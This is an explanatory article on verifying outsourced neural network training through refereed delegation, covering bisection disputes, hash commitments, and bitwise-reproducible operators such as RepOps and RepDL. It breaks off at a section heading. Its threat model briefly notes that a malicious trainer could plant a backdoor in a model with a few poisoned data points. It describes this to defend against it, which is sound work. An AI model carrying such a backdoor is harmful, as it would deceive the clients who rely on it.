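# Refereed Delegation of Neural Network Training with Reproducible Operators

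## What refereed delegation of a training run is and what it promises

Refereed delegation lets a client get a correct result from other people's computers, even if the client trusts none of the owners. The client gives the same job to two or more of them. If their answers match, the client accepts the answer. If they differ, a referee with very little computing power finds the step where the calculations diverge and checks only that step. The client gets the correct result as long as at least one of the parties is honest.

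Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, described the method for ordinary computer programs, and blockchain developers later adopted it for "optimistic rollups", which settle disputes over batches of transactions. Its use for training neural networks is recent, and much of the work comes from Gensyn, a company that is building an open market for machine-learning compute. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes Gensyn's protocol of the same name, which settles disputes between parties who claim to have carried out the same training run. The company's RepOps (Reproducible Operators) library provides mathematical operations that return identical results on different chips. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) reports on Gensyn's use of RepOps to train Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion parameters.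 Gensyn released the model with its data and intermediate checkpoints so that anyone can rerun any step of the training and compare the results.

### The client's problem

Training a model costs so much that many people who want one must rent the hardware. Even Open-1B, a small model, took 27.8 days to train on 48 Nvidia H100 GPUs. A client without such a cluster pays a compute provider, called the trainer, to carry out the run, and some weeks later receives a file of a billion or more numbers.

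The file does not show how the trainer produced it. A lazy trainer can stop early and return a model that is close to the one the client paid for. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, mention that a fine-tuning service may also skip part of the customer's data or use different settings from the ones it declared. A malicious trainer can add its own data to plant a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when a particular input triggers it. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a few data points are enough to do this. A backdoor is hard to detect by testing the finished model, because the model scores as it should and the client does not know which input to try.

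A client could check a trainer's result by rerunning the job, but that would take as much computation as the job itself. A client with enough hardware to do this would probably not have hired a trainer, and one who knew a trusted firm with enough hardware could have hired that firm in the first place. Hiring several trainers and accepting the majority result works only if most of them are honest, and it can't settle a disagreement between just two trainers.

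### Finding the step where two trainers part

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2013) need only one honest party in *Refereed delegation of computation*, the journal version of their earlier paper. A computation is a chain of steps, each of which turns one state of the machine into the next. They observe that if two parties start from the same state, claim to follow the same instructions and end in different states, there must be a first step that they entered with the same state and left with different ones. At least one of them got that step wrong, and the referee can find out who by carrying out that one step, however long the whole computation was.

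Take a training run of eight steps. Trainer A is honest. Trainer B follows the instructions except at step 6, where B slips in some data of its own. Both start from the state that the client specified, and they end with different models. The referee now asks both for their states at chosen points, each time halving the stretch in which the trouble must lie:

| The referee compares the states after | Result | The dispute lies within |
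|---|---|---|
| step 8 | different | steps 1 to 8 |
| step 4 | same | steps 5 to 8 |
| step 6 | different | steps 5 and 6 |
| step 5 | same | step 6 |

The referee starts from the state after step 5, which both trainers agree on, runs step 6, and compares the output with their two claims. The output matches A's claim, so the referee knows that B's result is wrong after doing one eighth of the work.

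An eighth is not a large saving, but the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Open-1B took 80,957 steps, and repeatedly halving the range would isolate one of them in 17 questions.

B gains nothing by lying in its answers. Suppose that B invents a false state after step 4, to lead the referee away from step 6. The referee then searches steps 1 to 4. Throughout the search the trainers agree on the state at the left end of the stretch and disagree on the state at the right end, so the search must stop at a single step with one agreed beginning and two rival endings. Since A is honest, the agreed beginning is the correct one, and A's ending is correct too. B has merely moved the place where the referee catches it. (Strictly, when a trainer's answers are inconsistent, halving may turn up a later parting than the earliest. One parting is all the referee needs.)

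Canetti, Riva and Rothblum described their protocol for Turing machines, the standard abstract model of a computer, and then adapted it to real x86 processors, where the state is the contents of the registers and memory. Their prototype, Quin, worked on Windows programs, and they tested it on live cloud servers. Training a large network differs mainly in scale, because the states take up many gigabytes and a single step is itself a large parallel computation.

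### States, steps and fingerprints

A *training step* starts with a batch of examples. In the forward pass, the network makes predictions and computes their error. The backward pass computes the gradients, which describe how each weight affects that error. The optimizer then updates the weights and its running records of past gradients. Each step in the main part of Open-1B's run processed about 4.7 million tokens, or pieces of text.

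A *checkpoint* is the saved weights and optimizer state after a given training step. Together with the data and settings, it is everything a trainer needs to continue, so it corresponds to the registers and memory of an ordinary program. Checkpoints are large. For a model with 8 billion weights at four bytes each, the weights take up 32 gigabytes and the state of the widely used Adam optimizer takes up another 64, for a total of 96 gigabytes per checkpoint.

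Each training step is made up of *operators*, which are single operations such as a matrix multiplication or a normalization. The *computational graph* shows which operators feed their results into which others. All parties put the operators in the same order, with each one after those it depends on, so the argument about the first disagreement also applies within a step. If two trainers start a step with the same checkpoint and end with different ones, there is a first operator to which they gave the same inputs but for which they claim different outputs. Verde narrows the dispute to that operator because a weak referee may be unable to run even one full training step. Arun and colleagues estimate that checking one operator takes about a hundredth of the memory and computation of a full step.

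Sending the referee a 96-gigabyte checkpoint for every question would be impractical, so the trainers send *hashes* instead. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns data of any size into a 32-byte string. The same data always give the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs that give the same one, a property called collision resistance. The hash of a checkpoint therefore works as a *commitment*. Once a trainer has sent it, the trainer cannot swap the checkpoint for another without the referee noticing, even though the referee has never seen the checkpoint.

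A *Merkle tree* extends this to many items at once. Given eight tensors (arrays of numbers), the trainer hashes each one, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four hashes. Repeating this leaves two, then one, called the root, which commits the trainer to all eight tensors. To prove that the sixth tensor is included, the trainer sends its hash and three others: the hashes of the fifth tensor, of the pair seven and eight, and of the block one to four. The referee recomputes the root from these and checks that it matches the original. The same proof for a million items needs only 20 accompanying hashes.

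### The guarantee

Suppose the client hires *k* trainers and each returns a different result. Arun and colleagues promise that if one trainer is honest, the referee will accept that trainer's output and prove the other *k* − 1 wrong. If none is honest, the referee will still expose *k* − 1 of them but accept the remaining trainer's output, which is also wrong.

With more than two trainers, the referee can repeat the two-party dispute as a knockout tournament. An honest output cannot lose a round, so it survives to the end. If every trainer is dishonest, the referee catches all but one. Each round still eliminates somebody, but the last trainer left has no opponent, and the referee can detect errors only when trainers disagree.

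Trainers who return the same output count as one, and they stand or fall together. With three trainers, a correct output C and wrong outputs W1, W2 and W3, some of the possible cases look like this:

| The trainers return | A majority vote accepts | The referee accepts | The referee exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, C, W1 | C | C | the trainer behind W1 |
| C, W1, W1 | W1 | C | both trainers behind W1 |
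| C, W1, W2 | nothing | C | the trainers behind W1 and W2 |
| W1, W2, W3 | nothing | a wrong output | two of the three |
| W1, W1, W1 | W1 | W1 | nobody |

The second row shows why a referee is useful, since one honest trainer defeats two who have conspired. The last row should worry a client, because if three trainers agree on the same wrong model, no dispute arises and the client pays all of them.

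How likely the last row is depends on who the trainers are. If each had a 10 percent chance of being dishonest, independently of the others, all three would be dishonest in about one job in a thousand. But independence is hard to guarantee, and cryptography can't ensure it. Arun and colleagues say the method needs a healthy supply of trainers who are unlikely to collude or to suffer related faults, for instance because they all rent from the same data center.

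"Correct" output here also means only the output that follows from the client's specified initial weights, data, data order and settings. If the client's dataset contains poisoned examples, an honest trainer will train on them, and the referee will rule in that trainer's favor. Donaghy and colleagues similarly concede that checking Open-1B's training run does not remove biases from the model, though it does tie the model to data that anyone can inspect.

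### Why the results must match to the last bit

So far we have assumed that two honest trainers get the same result. On ordinary software and mixed hardware they usually do not, because of how computers do basic arithmetic.

Computers store most of the numbers in a neural network in floating point, a format with a fixed number of significant digits. The common 32-bit version, FP32, has 24 binary digits of precision. It can hold every whole number up to 2²⁴, which is 16,777,216. Just beyond that it can hold only the even ones. Now add 1 twice, in two different ways:

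(16777216 + 1) + 1 = 16777216

16777216 + (1 + 1) = 16777218

In the top line, the first addition should give 16,777,217, which FP32 cannot hold. That number is exactly halfway between the two nearest FP32 numbers, and the standard rule for ties rounds it down to 16,777,216. The second 1 is lost in the same way. In the bottom line, the two 1s are added first to make 2, and adding that 2 gives 16,777,218, which FP32 can hold exactly. Both answers are correct under the rules of the format, but they differ because floating-point addition is not associative, meaning that the grouping of the terms can affect the answer.

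A neural network's computation consists largely of long sums. In a layer 2,048 numbers wide, one entry of a typical matrix product is a sum of 2,048 terms, and the order of addition depends on the hardware. An ordinary processor may add the terms in sequence. Donaghy and colleagues explain that a GPU may split them across thousands of parallel lanes and combine the partial sums in a pattern specific to that chip. Arun and colleagues add that even on one device, arranging the same data differently in memory can change the order.

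Such tiny errors tend not to cancel out, because each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced. A difference in the last digit of one weight slightly changes the gradients, which then change many other weights, and each step adds new rounding differences. If every step enlarged an existing difference by 1 percent, the difference would be about 21,000 times its original size after 1,000 steps and more than 400 million times after 2,000. In real runs the growth is less even, and it stops once the two runs have become two different models. Some rules in a training recipe can also turn a small difference into a large one immediately. The recipe for Open-1B skips five updates whenever the size of the gradient exceeds 5, so a run that measured 4.9999999 would continue updating while one that measured 5.0000001 would skip.

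Both models may be equally good, so a client who cared only about quality would have no reason to mind. But the referee compares hashes, which don't measure closeness. Changing one bit in a 96-gigabyte checkpoint produces a completely different hash, so two honest trainers with different chips would look exactly like an honest trainer and a cheat. The referee would find the operator where their results diverge, recompute it on its own hardware, and rule against the trainer whose chip gave a different result. This would void the guarantee that protects every honest trainer.

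A computation is *deterministic* if it gives the same result every time on the same machine with the same software. Most machine-learning frameworks have a setting for this. A computation is *bitwise reproducible* if it gives the same result, to the last bit, on different hardware, such as an ordinary processor and a GPU. A training run can be deterministic on each of two machines and still produce a different model on each. According to Gensyn's *Verde* announcement, honest parties can get different outputs even on two chips from the same maker, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100. Refereed delegation among strangers who use their own equipment therefore needs bitwise reproducibility, which RepOps provides chiefly by fixing the order of every sum.

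### Between proofs and spot checks

Refereed delegation is a compromise between two other ways of checking a training run, cryptographic proofs and heuristic spot checks. With a proof, a single trainer can convince anybody without a second trainer. But proofs of training still take a great deal of computation, since training is what *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls "long-running, stateful, often randomized". Xia and colleagues put the time needed to prove one step of low-rank fine-tuning, which adjusts only a small add-on to a fixed model of 3 to 13 billion parameters, at two to four minutes, roughly a thousand times as long as the step itself. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, consider proving the full training process computationally prohibitive for large language models. They instead prove how well the finished model scores on test data that an auditor picks, which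 leaves open how the trainer produced it. Heuristic checks take far less computation. In the scheme of Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, the trainer keeps checkpoints and a verifier reruns selected stretches between them, allowing for some hardware noise. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, include such a test in their own protocol, but it takes too much computation to use on more than a small share of the run. Arun and colleagues object that these methods lack rigorous guarantees and that other researchers have demonstrated practical attacks on them. Refereed delegation gives an exact guarantee for a small multiple of the run's computation. However, the client must pay for the training at least twice and find one honest trainer, and outsiders get no short proof that they can check alone.

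## Specifying the run so that only one result is correct

A referee can rule fairly between two trainers only if the client's instructions lead to exactly one result. Arun and colleagues designed Verde so that, once the parties control every source of randomness, at most one of two conflicting records of the same operation can be valid. If the instructions leave a choice open, two honest trainers may choose differently, and the referee may then rule against one who did nothing wrong.

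Ordinary training recipes leave many choices open because a researcher who only wants a similar model doesn't need the details. Even a detailed description can have a gap. Donaghy and colleagues report that Open-1B's rule of skipping five updates after a gradient above 5 took effect twice, at steps 1,782 and 43,737. But their statistics also show a gradient of size 7.06 at step 247, during the warm-up, with no skip. The training code presumably makes an exception for the warm-up. Anyone who implemented the description alone would skip five updates there and finish with a different model. An exact rerun therefore has to use the released code and data as its specification, with the prose as a guide to them.

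### What the parties have to fix

In Verde, the client supplies the model's graph, its initial weights, the training data, and settings such as the optimizer and the global batch size (the number of examples per step across all GPUs). A run on a cluster requires further choices, and the middle column below gives Open-1B's.

| Item | Open-1B's choice | What happens if it stays open |
|---|---|---|
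| Graph and operator order | A 24-layer transformer | Trainers list the same operations differently, so their records differ even where the numbers agree |
| Initial weights | Random, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02, cut off at two standard deviations | Trainers differ before step 1 |
| Data and tokenizer | Four public datasets and a new tokenizer with 128,256 entries | The same text turns into different tokens |
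| Data order | One fixed stream | The same step uses different examples |
| Optimizer | AdamW with β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.95, ε = 10⁻⁸, and weight decay of 0.1 on some weights only | Trainers differ from the first update |
| Batch schedule | About 3.1, then 4.7, then 9.4 million tokens per step | Trainers agree until the batch size changes |
| Seed | 42 | Every random choice differs |
| Number formats | 16-bit weights, 32-bit optimizer state, 8-bit arithmetic in most large multiplications | Trainers round at different points |
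| Cluster layout | Six machines with eight GPUs each | Gradient sums differ in their last bits |
| Software version | The released training code | An update to one kernel changes the result |

Arun and colleagues represent the graph in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a standard file format. Most graphs have several topological orders, in which each operator comes after those it depends on. In a transformer's attention layer, for example, the query and key projections use the same input but don't depend on each other, so either can come first. The parties must therefore agree on one order.

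The parties must also agree on what counts as a single operator. Open-1B merges two projections in each feed-forward block into one matrix multiplication. A trainer who did them separately might get the same numbers but would list two operators where everyone else lists one. If trainers disagree about the graph, the referee can check their versions against the client's. That works for the forward pass, which the client's file describes directly. Software derives the backward pass from that description, so the parties must agree on that software too.

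A batch schedule must specify which batch size to use for a step that crosses a boundary. Open-1B uses 3,145,728 tokens per step until it has consumed 4 billion tokens, then moves to a larger batch. Four billion divided by 3,145,728 is about 1,271.6, so the boundary falls partway through step 1,272. The published total of 80,957 steps exactly matches a schedule in which the step that crosses each boundary keeps the old size. A trainer who switched one step early would group the same data into different batches from then on.

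The result depends on the number format used at every point where the program rounds. Open-1B stores its weights in bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit format with only eight significant binary digits. Just above 1, neighboring BF16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. Suppose an update adds two terms of 0.003 to a weight of 1. Rounding to BF16 after each addition leaves the weight at 1, because 1.003 is closer to 1 than to 1.0078, while adding both terms in FP32 and then rounding gives 1.0078. Open-1B's optimizer does the whole update in FP32 and rounds once per step. An instruction that said only "BF16 weights" would not specify when to round.

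### Random numbers that do not depend on the machine

Training uses random numbers to set the initial weights and order the data. Many training runs also use dropout, which sets randomly chosen values to zero. A shared seed is not enough to make these choices agree across hardware. Donaghy and colleagues point out that CPUs, Nvidia GPUs and Apple GPUs each have their own random number generator, so the same seed produces a different sequence on each.

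Even on one chip, the result can depend on how the program divides the work. An ordinary random number generator keeps an internal state and updates it each time it produces a number, so a GPU runs many generators side by side, one for each parallel lane. Suppose a tensor needs eight random values, at positions 0 to 7. With two lanes, each lane fills four positions in a row, and position 2 gets the third number from the first lane. With four lanes, each lane fills two positions, so position 2 gets the first number from the second lane, which is a different value even though the seed is the same.

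A counter-based generator avoids this by having no state to update. It computes the value at position *i* directly from the seed and *i*, so position 2 gets the same value however many lanes there are and whichever lane does the work. In 2011, Salmon, Moraes and colleagues showed in *Parallel Random Numbers* that such generators can have excellent statistical properties, and recommended them for GPUs and clusters because they are easy to run in parallel. Their software library, *Random123*, includes a generator called Philox, which scrambles the counter with integer multiplications. Integer arithmetic has no rounding, so it does not suffer from the floating-point problem. (Turning the integers into normally distributed weights takes further arithmetic, which the parties also have to fix.)

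The first version of RepOps relied on the random number generators in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, and CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Open-1B instead draws its initial weights from a Philox stream. The parties must still number the weights in the same order. If one trainer counts along the rows of a matrix and another down the columns, they will put the same random values in different places.

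Another remedy is to use less randomness. Open-1B has no dropout. Donaghy and colleagues also ran into an instability in their 8-bit arithmetic. The usual fix is stochastic rounding, which rounds numbers up or down at random, but this would have required a counter-based generator inside the optimizer. They instead recomputed the spacing of the 8-bit grid from the current weights at every step, which uses no randomness and added about 2 percent to the step time.

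### One data stream for any number of GPUs

Conventional data loaders can repeat the same data order on the same cluster, but the order changes with the number of GPUs because each GPU has its own generator and its own share of the files. An auditor with one GPU therefore could not reconstruct the batches that 48 GPUs had processed.

Donaghy and colleagues solve this by defining the whole sequence of training data before they divide it among GPUs. Three pseudorandom generators determine the sequence:

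- The source generator picks the dataset that supplies the next document. Its seed is the training seed alone.
- The shard generator shuffles the files, or shards, of each dataset. Its seed combines the training seed, a hash of the dataset's name, and the number of the current pass through the data.
- The document generator shuffles the documents within a shard. Its seed also includes the shard.

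Small details can spoil this. The dataset's name is hashed with SHA-256 because Python's built-in hash gives different values each time the program starts. The science and mathematics collection makes up 8 percent of the tokens, but its documents are so long that the source generator should choose it for only about 1.6 percent of the documents. These odds depend on the tokenizer because document lengths are measured in tokens.

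The program then joins the selected documents, with a separator token after each, and cuts the result into windows of 4,097 tokens. The model reads the first 4,096 tokens of each window and predicts the last 4,096, so each target is the token after its input. A trainer who cut every 4,096 tokens instead would be one token off in the second window and 1,151 tokens off by the last window of a 1,152-window step. One extra token in an early document would also shift every later window.

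Only now do the GPUs come in. If there are *R* of them, numbered from 0, window *m* goes to the GPU whose number is *m* mod *R*, the remainder when *m* is divided by *R*. Take a training step of eight windows, W0 to W7:

| Cluster | GPU 0 | GPU 1 | GPU 2 | GPU 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 GPUs | W0, W2, W4, W6 | W1, W3, W5, W7 | – | – |
| 4 GPUs | W0, W4 | W1, W5 | W2, W6 | W3, W7 |

Both clusters process the same eight windows in this step and begin the next step with W8. A single machine can also process W0 to W7 alone, but the batch size must stay at eight. If each GPU kept its four windows when the cluster doubled, each step would contain 16 windows, and the training run would be different.

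The work should also divide evenly among the GPUs. In the main part of Open-1B's run, each step had 288 micro-batches, which are groups of four windows that a GPU processes together. With 48 GPUs, each gets six micro-batches, but with 40, eight would be left over, and most of the cluster would sit idle while a few GPUs finished them.

A fixed stream gives every cluster the same data, but the gradients can still differ. Two GPUs and four GPUs add up the contributions of the eight windows in different groups, which can change the last bits of the result. The specification must therefore include the cluster layout, so that others can repeat the grouping on their own hardware.

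An auditor who starts in the middle of the run also needs to know the position in the data stream. Open-1B saves a small record of the documents used from each dataset, the number of passes, the state of the source generator and any tokens left over from the last window. Engineering problems split the training into seven segments, which tested this record in practice. After each restart, Donaghy and colleagues compared the hashes of the repeated steps with the earlier hashes.

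### The software version is part of the specification

A program's results can easily change even when its settings don't, as Gensyn's Reproducible Execution Environment (REE) shows. REE runs trained language models rather than training them, but it uses the same kind of reproducible kernels. It comes as a container, which packages a program with the exact versions of the software it needs.

Gensyn's documentation lists output changes in three successive releases. Version 0.6.0 changed the last bits produced by one kernel for RMSNorm, a common type of normalization. Version 0.7.0 changed how some kernels treat negative zero and extremely small numbers, and its newer text-processing library splits prompts into different tokens for some models, including OLMo-1B. Version 0.8.0 changed some attention results on Nvidia GPUs for contexts longer than 256 tokens. Two honest parties running different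 versions could therefore get different answers, even though each version is bitwise reproducible across chips.

Default settings can cause the same problem. On Apple chips, version 0.8.0 defaults to BF16, while earlier versions defaulted to another 16-bit format. Even within that version, the default maximum output length is 50 tokens in the text interface and 300 on the command line.

Specifying a version of the code makes its bugs part of the specification. While developing Open-1B, Donaghy and colleagues found that their 8-bit attention code produced zero gradients for the queries. If a client had specified that code, the correct result would have been the one with zero gradients, and a trainer who repaired the bug would have lost the dispute.

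Anyone repeating an old run needs the old software. This is a weakness of Gensyn's system because, according to Gensyn's *Reproducible Execution Environment (REE)*, parts of REE are proprietary and users download them from the company's servers. If the company stops offering those parts, an auditor can't rebuild them from source code.

### What a receipt can establish

After each run, REE writes a receipt, a small file that ties the output to the inputs. Its final hash covers six other hashes, which identify the model revision, configuration, prompt, tool definitions, sampling settings and output tokens. The receipt also records the chip, but the final hash doesn't cover it, which is right if the chip doesn't affect the output. Leaving out the REE version is harder to defend, because someone could change the version number in a receipt without changing the final hash, and a checker could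 then use the wrong software.

A receipt can be validated or verified. *Validating* it means recomputing the hashes from the data in the file, which takes almost no work and can reveal corruption or clumsy tampering. But a cheat can invent an output, hash it correctly and produce a receipt that validates. *Verifying* it means running the model again and comparing the new output with the recorded one. In *Introducing REE*, Ortega, Decker and Boneville explain that independent rerunning is the point of the system, and that even a verified receipt does not show that the prompt was truthful or the model right.

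An older receipt can pass validation but fail verification under version 0.8.0, and that failure does not prove that its maker cheated. Gensyn advises users to verify a receipt with the version that generated it, and a referee in a training dispute would have to do the same.

### A checklist for a complete specification

A client can test a specification by asking whether a stranger could carry out the run without asking any questions:

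- Do all parties get the same hash for the initial checkpoint?
- Can someone who knows nothing about the cluster produce the contents of any given window?
- Does every random value depend only on a stated seed and a numbered position?
- Do the parties have one agreed list of operators, including those of the backward pass and the optimizer?
- Is it clear where each number is rounded, and to which format?
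- Does every threshold come with a rule for exact ties, exceptions and the step that crosses it?
- Does the specification give the cluster layout and replace every default with an explicit value?
- Do hashes or exact version numbers identify all the software and data, and will both still be available when a dispute arises?
- Have two parties with different hardware run a trial, restarted it from a checkpoint and compared hashes? The trial should force rare events to occur, since the first 1,000 steps of Open-1B included neither a skipped update nor a change of batch size.

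## Making each operator give the same bits on different chips

Two trainers can follow the same complete specification and still get different results, because their chips may carry out the same operator differently. Xie, Zhang and Chen (2025), in *RepDL*, trace these differences to two causes: hardware and software libraries compute basic functions with different precision, and they combine the results in different orders. Their library, RepDL, which Microsoft put online in 2023, replaces common PyTorch operators with versions that avoid both problems. Arun and colleagues describe it as the first open-source library of its kind that they know of and built RepOps on the same approach.

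Both libraries need a rule for every choice that a chip or compiler might otherwise make. Almost any rule will give matching results, as long as everyone uses the same one.

### A fixed order for every sum

Multiplying a matrix A by a matrix B takes three nested loops. RepOps arranges them like this, where K is the number of terms in each sum:

```
for each row i of A:               # any order, in parallel
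    for each column j of B:        # any order, in parallel
        total = 0
        for k = 0, 1, ..., K-1:    # always in this order
            total = total + A[i,k] * B[k,j]
        C[i,j] = total
```

The two outer loops pick an entry of the output, and the inner loop computes the sum for that entry. Each entry has its own running total, so a GPU can compute entry (0, 0) before, after or at the same time as entry (5, 7) without changing either total. Only the order of additions in the inner loop can affect the result, so RepOps runs that loop in sequence and lets the other two run in any order or in parallel.

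With large matrices, this leaves plenty of parallel work. When one of Open-1B's feed-forward blocks processes a micro-batch of 16,384 tokens, its last multiplication has 16,384 × 2,048 outputs, or about 34 million separate sums. Xie and colleagues give the example of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network in which some layers have 802,816 independent sums per image, while an Nvidia A100 has only 6,912 cores. The method is less efficient for small matrices, which have too few sums to use all the cores.

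Fast kernels divide the output into rectangular tiles and load the data for each tile into fast on-chip memory. According to Gensyn's *Internals*, a description of how RepOps kernels work, the output tile can vary with the chip's memory, but the reduction tile is the same size on every chip. The reduction tile is the group of terms along the inner loop that a kernel handles together. To see why its size can matter, take the eight FP32 numbers 2²⁴, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1. Suppose a kernel adds up each tile separately and then adds the tile totals from left to right:

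| Terms per reduction tile | Tile totals | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16,777,216 | 16,777,216 |
| 4 | 16,777,216 and 4 | 16,777,220 |
| 2 | 16,777,216, 2, 2 and 2 | 16,777,222 |

The exact sum is 16,777,223. A 1 added directly to 2²⁴ is lost to rounding, and more 1s are lost with larger tiles. Changing the output tile doesn't have this effect because it only moves whole sums from one group of threads to another.

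Some kernels could also safely vary the reduction tile. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, explain that if a kernel carries one running total from each tile to the next, the tile size affects only its speed. The bits can change when a kernel cuts the sum and starts a new total from zero. Such cuts are common because they let several groups of threads share one long sum, a technique called split-K. For one multiplication on the GB300 chip, Yang and colleagues found that Nvidia's cuBLAS library cuts a sum of 576 terms into three parts of 192. cuBLAS chooses the cuts with a closed cost model, and its choice can change with the chip and the library version. A reproducible kernel can also use split-K if it always cuts the sum in the same places. Gensyn added a split-K attention kernel to REE in version 0.8.0, which probably explains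 why that version changed some results for long contexts.

The fixed order can also be pairwise, meaning that a kernel adds the terms in pairs, then adds the pairs' totals in pairs, and so on. Sequential and pairwise addition both take 2,047 additions to sum 2,048 terms, but sequential additions must run one after another, while pairwise additions can run in 11 parallel rounds. RepDL adds in sequence by default and offers pairwise addition under a different function name. Yang and colleagues built a pairwise order into the compiler for Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels. In their tests, 19 of 27 kernels ran within 10 percent of the speed of versions that could add in any order.

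Even an ordinary processor may not add a list of numbers from first to last. *A Second-Moment Theory for Floating-Point Reduction Trees*, a 2026 paper on rounding errors, reconstructs the sum function in NumPy, Python's standard numerical library, on an Apple M3 Max. The reconstructed function keeps eight running totals within each block of 128 numbers. A referee who wrote a plain loop could therefore get a different result from an honest trainer who called NumPy on the same machine.

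### One rounding or two

The line that adds A[i,k] * B[k,j] to the total can still be computed in two ways. A chip can multiply, round, add and round again, or it can use a *fused multiply-add*, a single instruction that rounds only once, at the end. Compilers choose between the two case by case, and their choices differ from chip to chip.

Take a = 1 + 2⁻¹² and c = −(1 + 2⁻¹¹), both of which FP32 can hold exactly, and compute a × a + c. The exact product is

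a × a = 1 + 2⁻¹¹ + 2⁻²⁴

Just above 1, neighboring FP32 numbers are 2⁻²³ apart, so the last term is exactly half a step. The rule for ties rounds the product down to 1 + 2⁻¹¹, and the two methods then give different answers:

Separate: (1 + 2⁻¹¹) − (1 + 2⁻¹¹) = 0

Fused: (1 + 2⁻¹¹ + 2⁻²⁴) − (1 + 2⁻¹¹) = 2⁻²⁴

Donaghy and colleagues say the two methods differ by one unit in the last place. That is about right for the product, but when large terms cancel, as they do here, the result can consist entirely of rounding error.

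Gensyn's documents describe opposite conventions for using fused multiply-add instructions. Donaghy and colleagues write that RepOps disables fusion on CPUs and uses separate multiply and add instructions on GPUs. According to Gensyn's documentation for REE 0.8.0, all accumulation uses fused instructions. Both descriptions can be correct if they refer to different kernels or versions. Either convention gives reproducible results if all parties use it, but a referee with fused kernels could rule against an honest trainer with unfused ones, so the parties must know which convention their version follows.

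In RepDL, Xie and colleagues switch off the compiler options that rearrange formulas but leave on the one that permits fused instructions. This carries some risk, because the compiler may or may not fuse, and some formulas can be fused in more than one way. In x × y − z × w, the compiler can fuse the subtraction with either product. If all four numbers equal the *a* above, fusing the first product gives 2⁻²⁴, fusing the second gives −2⁻²⁴, and fusing neither gives 0. A kernel that specifies the exact instruction avoids this uncertainty.

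### Numbers close to zero

The smallest positive number that FP32 can hold at full precision is 2⁻¹²⁶, or about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸. Smaller numbers, down to 2⁻¹⁴⁹, are called *subnormal* and have fewer significant digits. Many chips process them slowly. Donaghy and colleagues explain that Apple's GPUs treat them as zero, whereas ordinary processors and Nvidia GPUs keep them by default.

In flush-to-zero mode, a chip replaces subnormal results with zero, and in denormals-are-zero mode it does the same to subnormal inputs. Apple's GPUs do both, so RepOps makes the other chips do both. Donaghy and colleagues present making every machine behave like the least capable one as a general principle for getting the same bits from all of them.

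A number this small can cause a dispute without affecting the model. Open-1B's optimizer keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradients. Suppose a weight's average is zero and its next gradient is 10⁻²⁰. The squared gradient is 10⁻⁴⁰, and the optimizer adds 5 percent of it, or 5 × 10⁻⁴², to the average. One chip stores this subnormal number and another stores zero. Both then update the weight identically, because the optimizer adds 10⁻⁸ to the square root of the average before dividing by the sum, and the difference is lost to rounding. But the average is part of the checkpoint, so the two trainers' hashes don't match.

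The rule also has to specify the sign of zero. Floating point has a positive and a negative zero, which compare as equal but have different bits. If one kernel turns a tiny negative number into 0 and another turns it into −0, the hashes of their outputs will differ.

### Exponentials, sines and longer formulas

IEEE 754, the main standard for floating-point arithmetic, specifies the exact result of an addition, multiplication, division or square root. It only recommends a result for functions such as exponentials and sines, and libraries return different results. For example, Xie and colleagues note that the logarithm's precision differs between the GNU C library and Intel's math library.

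RepDL solves this with *correct rounding*, which means returning the floating-point number closest to the exact mathematical value. With a rule for ties, only one number qualifies, so two programs that use different methods will still agree. It can be hard to tell whether a calculation is precise enough to round. Suppose a program must round to three decimal places and has calculated 2.7185, with a possible error of 0.00001. The exact value could lie on either side of the midpoint between 2.718 and 2.719, so the program has to calculate more digits. RepDL handles such cases with existing libraries or higher-precision algorithms.

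According to Gensyn, RepOps has its own correctly rounded versions of the exponential, sine and hyperbolic tangent. For the error function, which is part of the common activation function GELU, it uses fixed-point arithmetic with extra precision. Fixed-point arithmetic represents a fraction as a whole number of very small units, so every chip can do the same integer operations. The result doesn't have to be correctly rounded, because a small error doesn't affect reproducibility if it is the same on every chip.

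Many operators combine several basic operations, which can be written in more than one algebraically equivalent way. Batch normalization subtracts a mean μ from an input x, multiplies by a scale s and adds a constant b. Xie and colleagues point out that libraries implement this in different ways, including s × (x − μ) + b and s × x + (b − s × μ). In FP32, these two formulas can give different results. If x is 10,000,001, μ is 10,000,000, s is 0.1 and b is 0, the first gives 0.1. The second, with separate multiplications and additions, gives 1,000,000.125 − 1,000,000 = 0.125, because FP32 numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart. RepDL gives each order of calculation its own function name, so a program has to choose one.

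### Dividing by six

Donaghy and colleagues found that CPUs and Nvidia GPUs can give different results when they divide a tensor by a constant whole number. The CPU divides and rounds correctly, while Nvidia's CUDA software multiplies by the reciprocal. Multiplying is faster but adds a rounding error, because most reciprocals have no exact floating-point form.

Open-1B averages its gradients over six machines. If six gradients add up to 5, the two methods give neighboring FP32 numbers:

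5 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.83333331

5 × (1/6) ≈ 0.83333337

Division comes closer to the exact answer here, but Open-1B multiplies by the reciprocal both on the cluster and when an auditor replays a step on one machine. A test with eight machines would not have revealed the problem because FP32 can represent 1/8 exactly, so the two methods agree.

Microsoft's *RepDL*, by contrast, always uses correctly rounded division. Its repository lists division by 10 and square roots among the PyTorch operations that can differ between devices even in PyTorch's deterministic mode.

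### Integer sums are exact in any order

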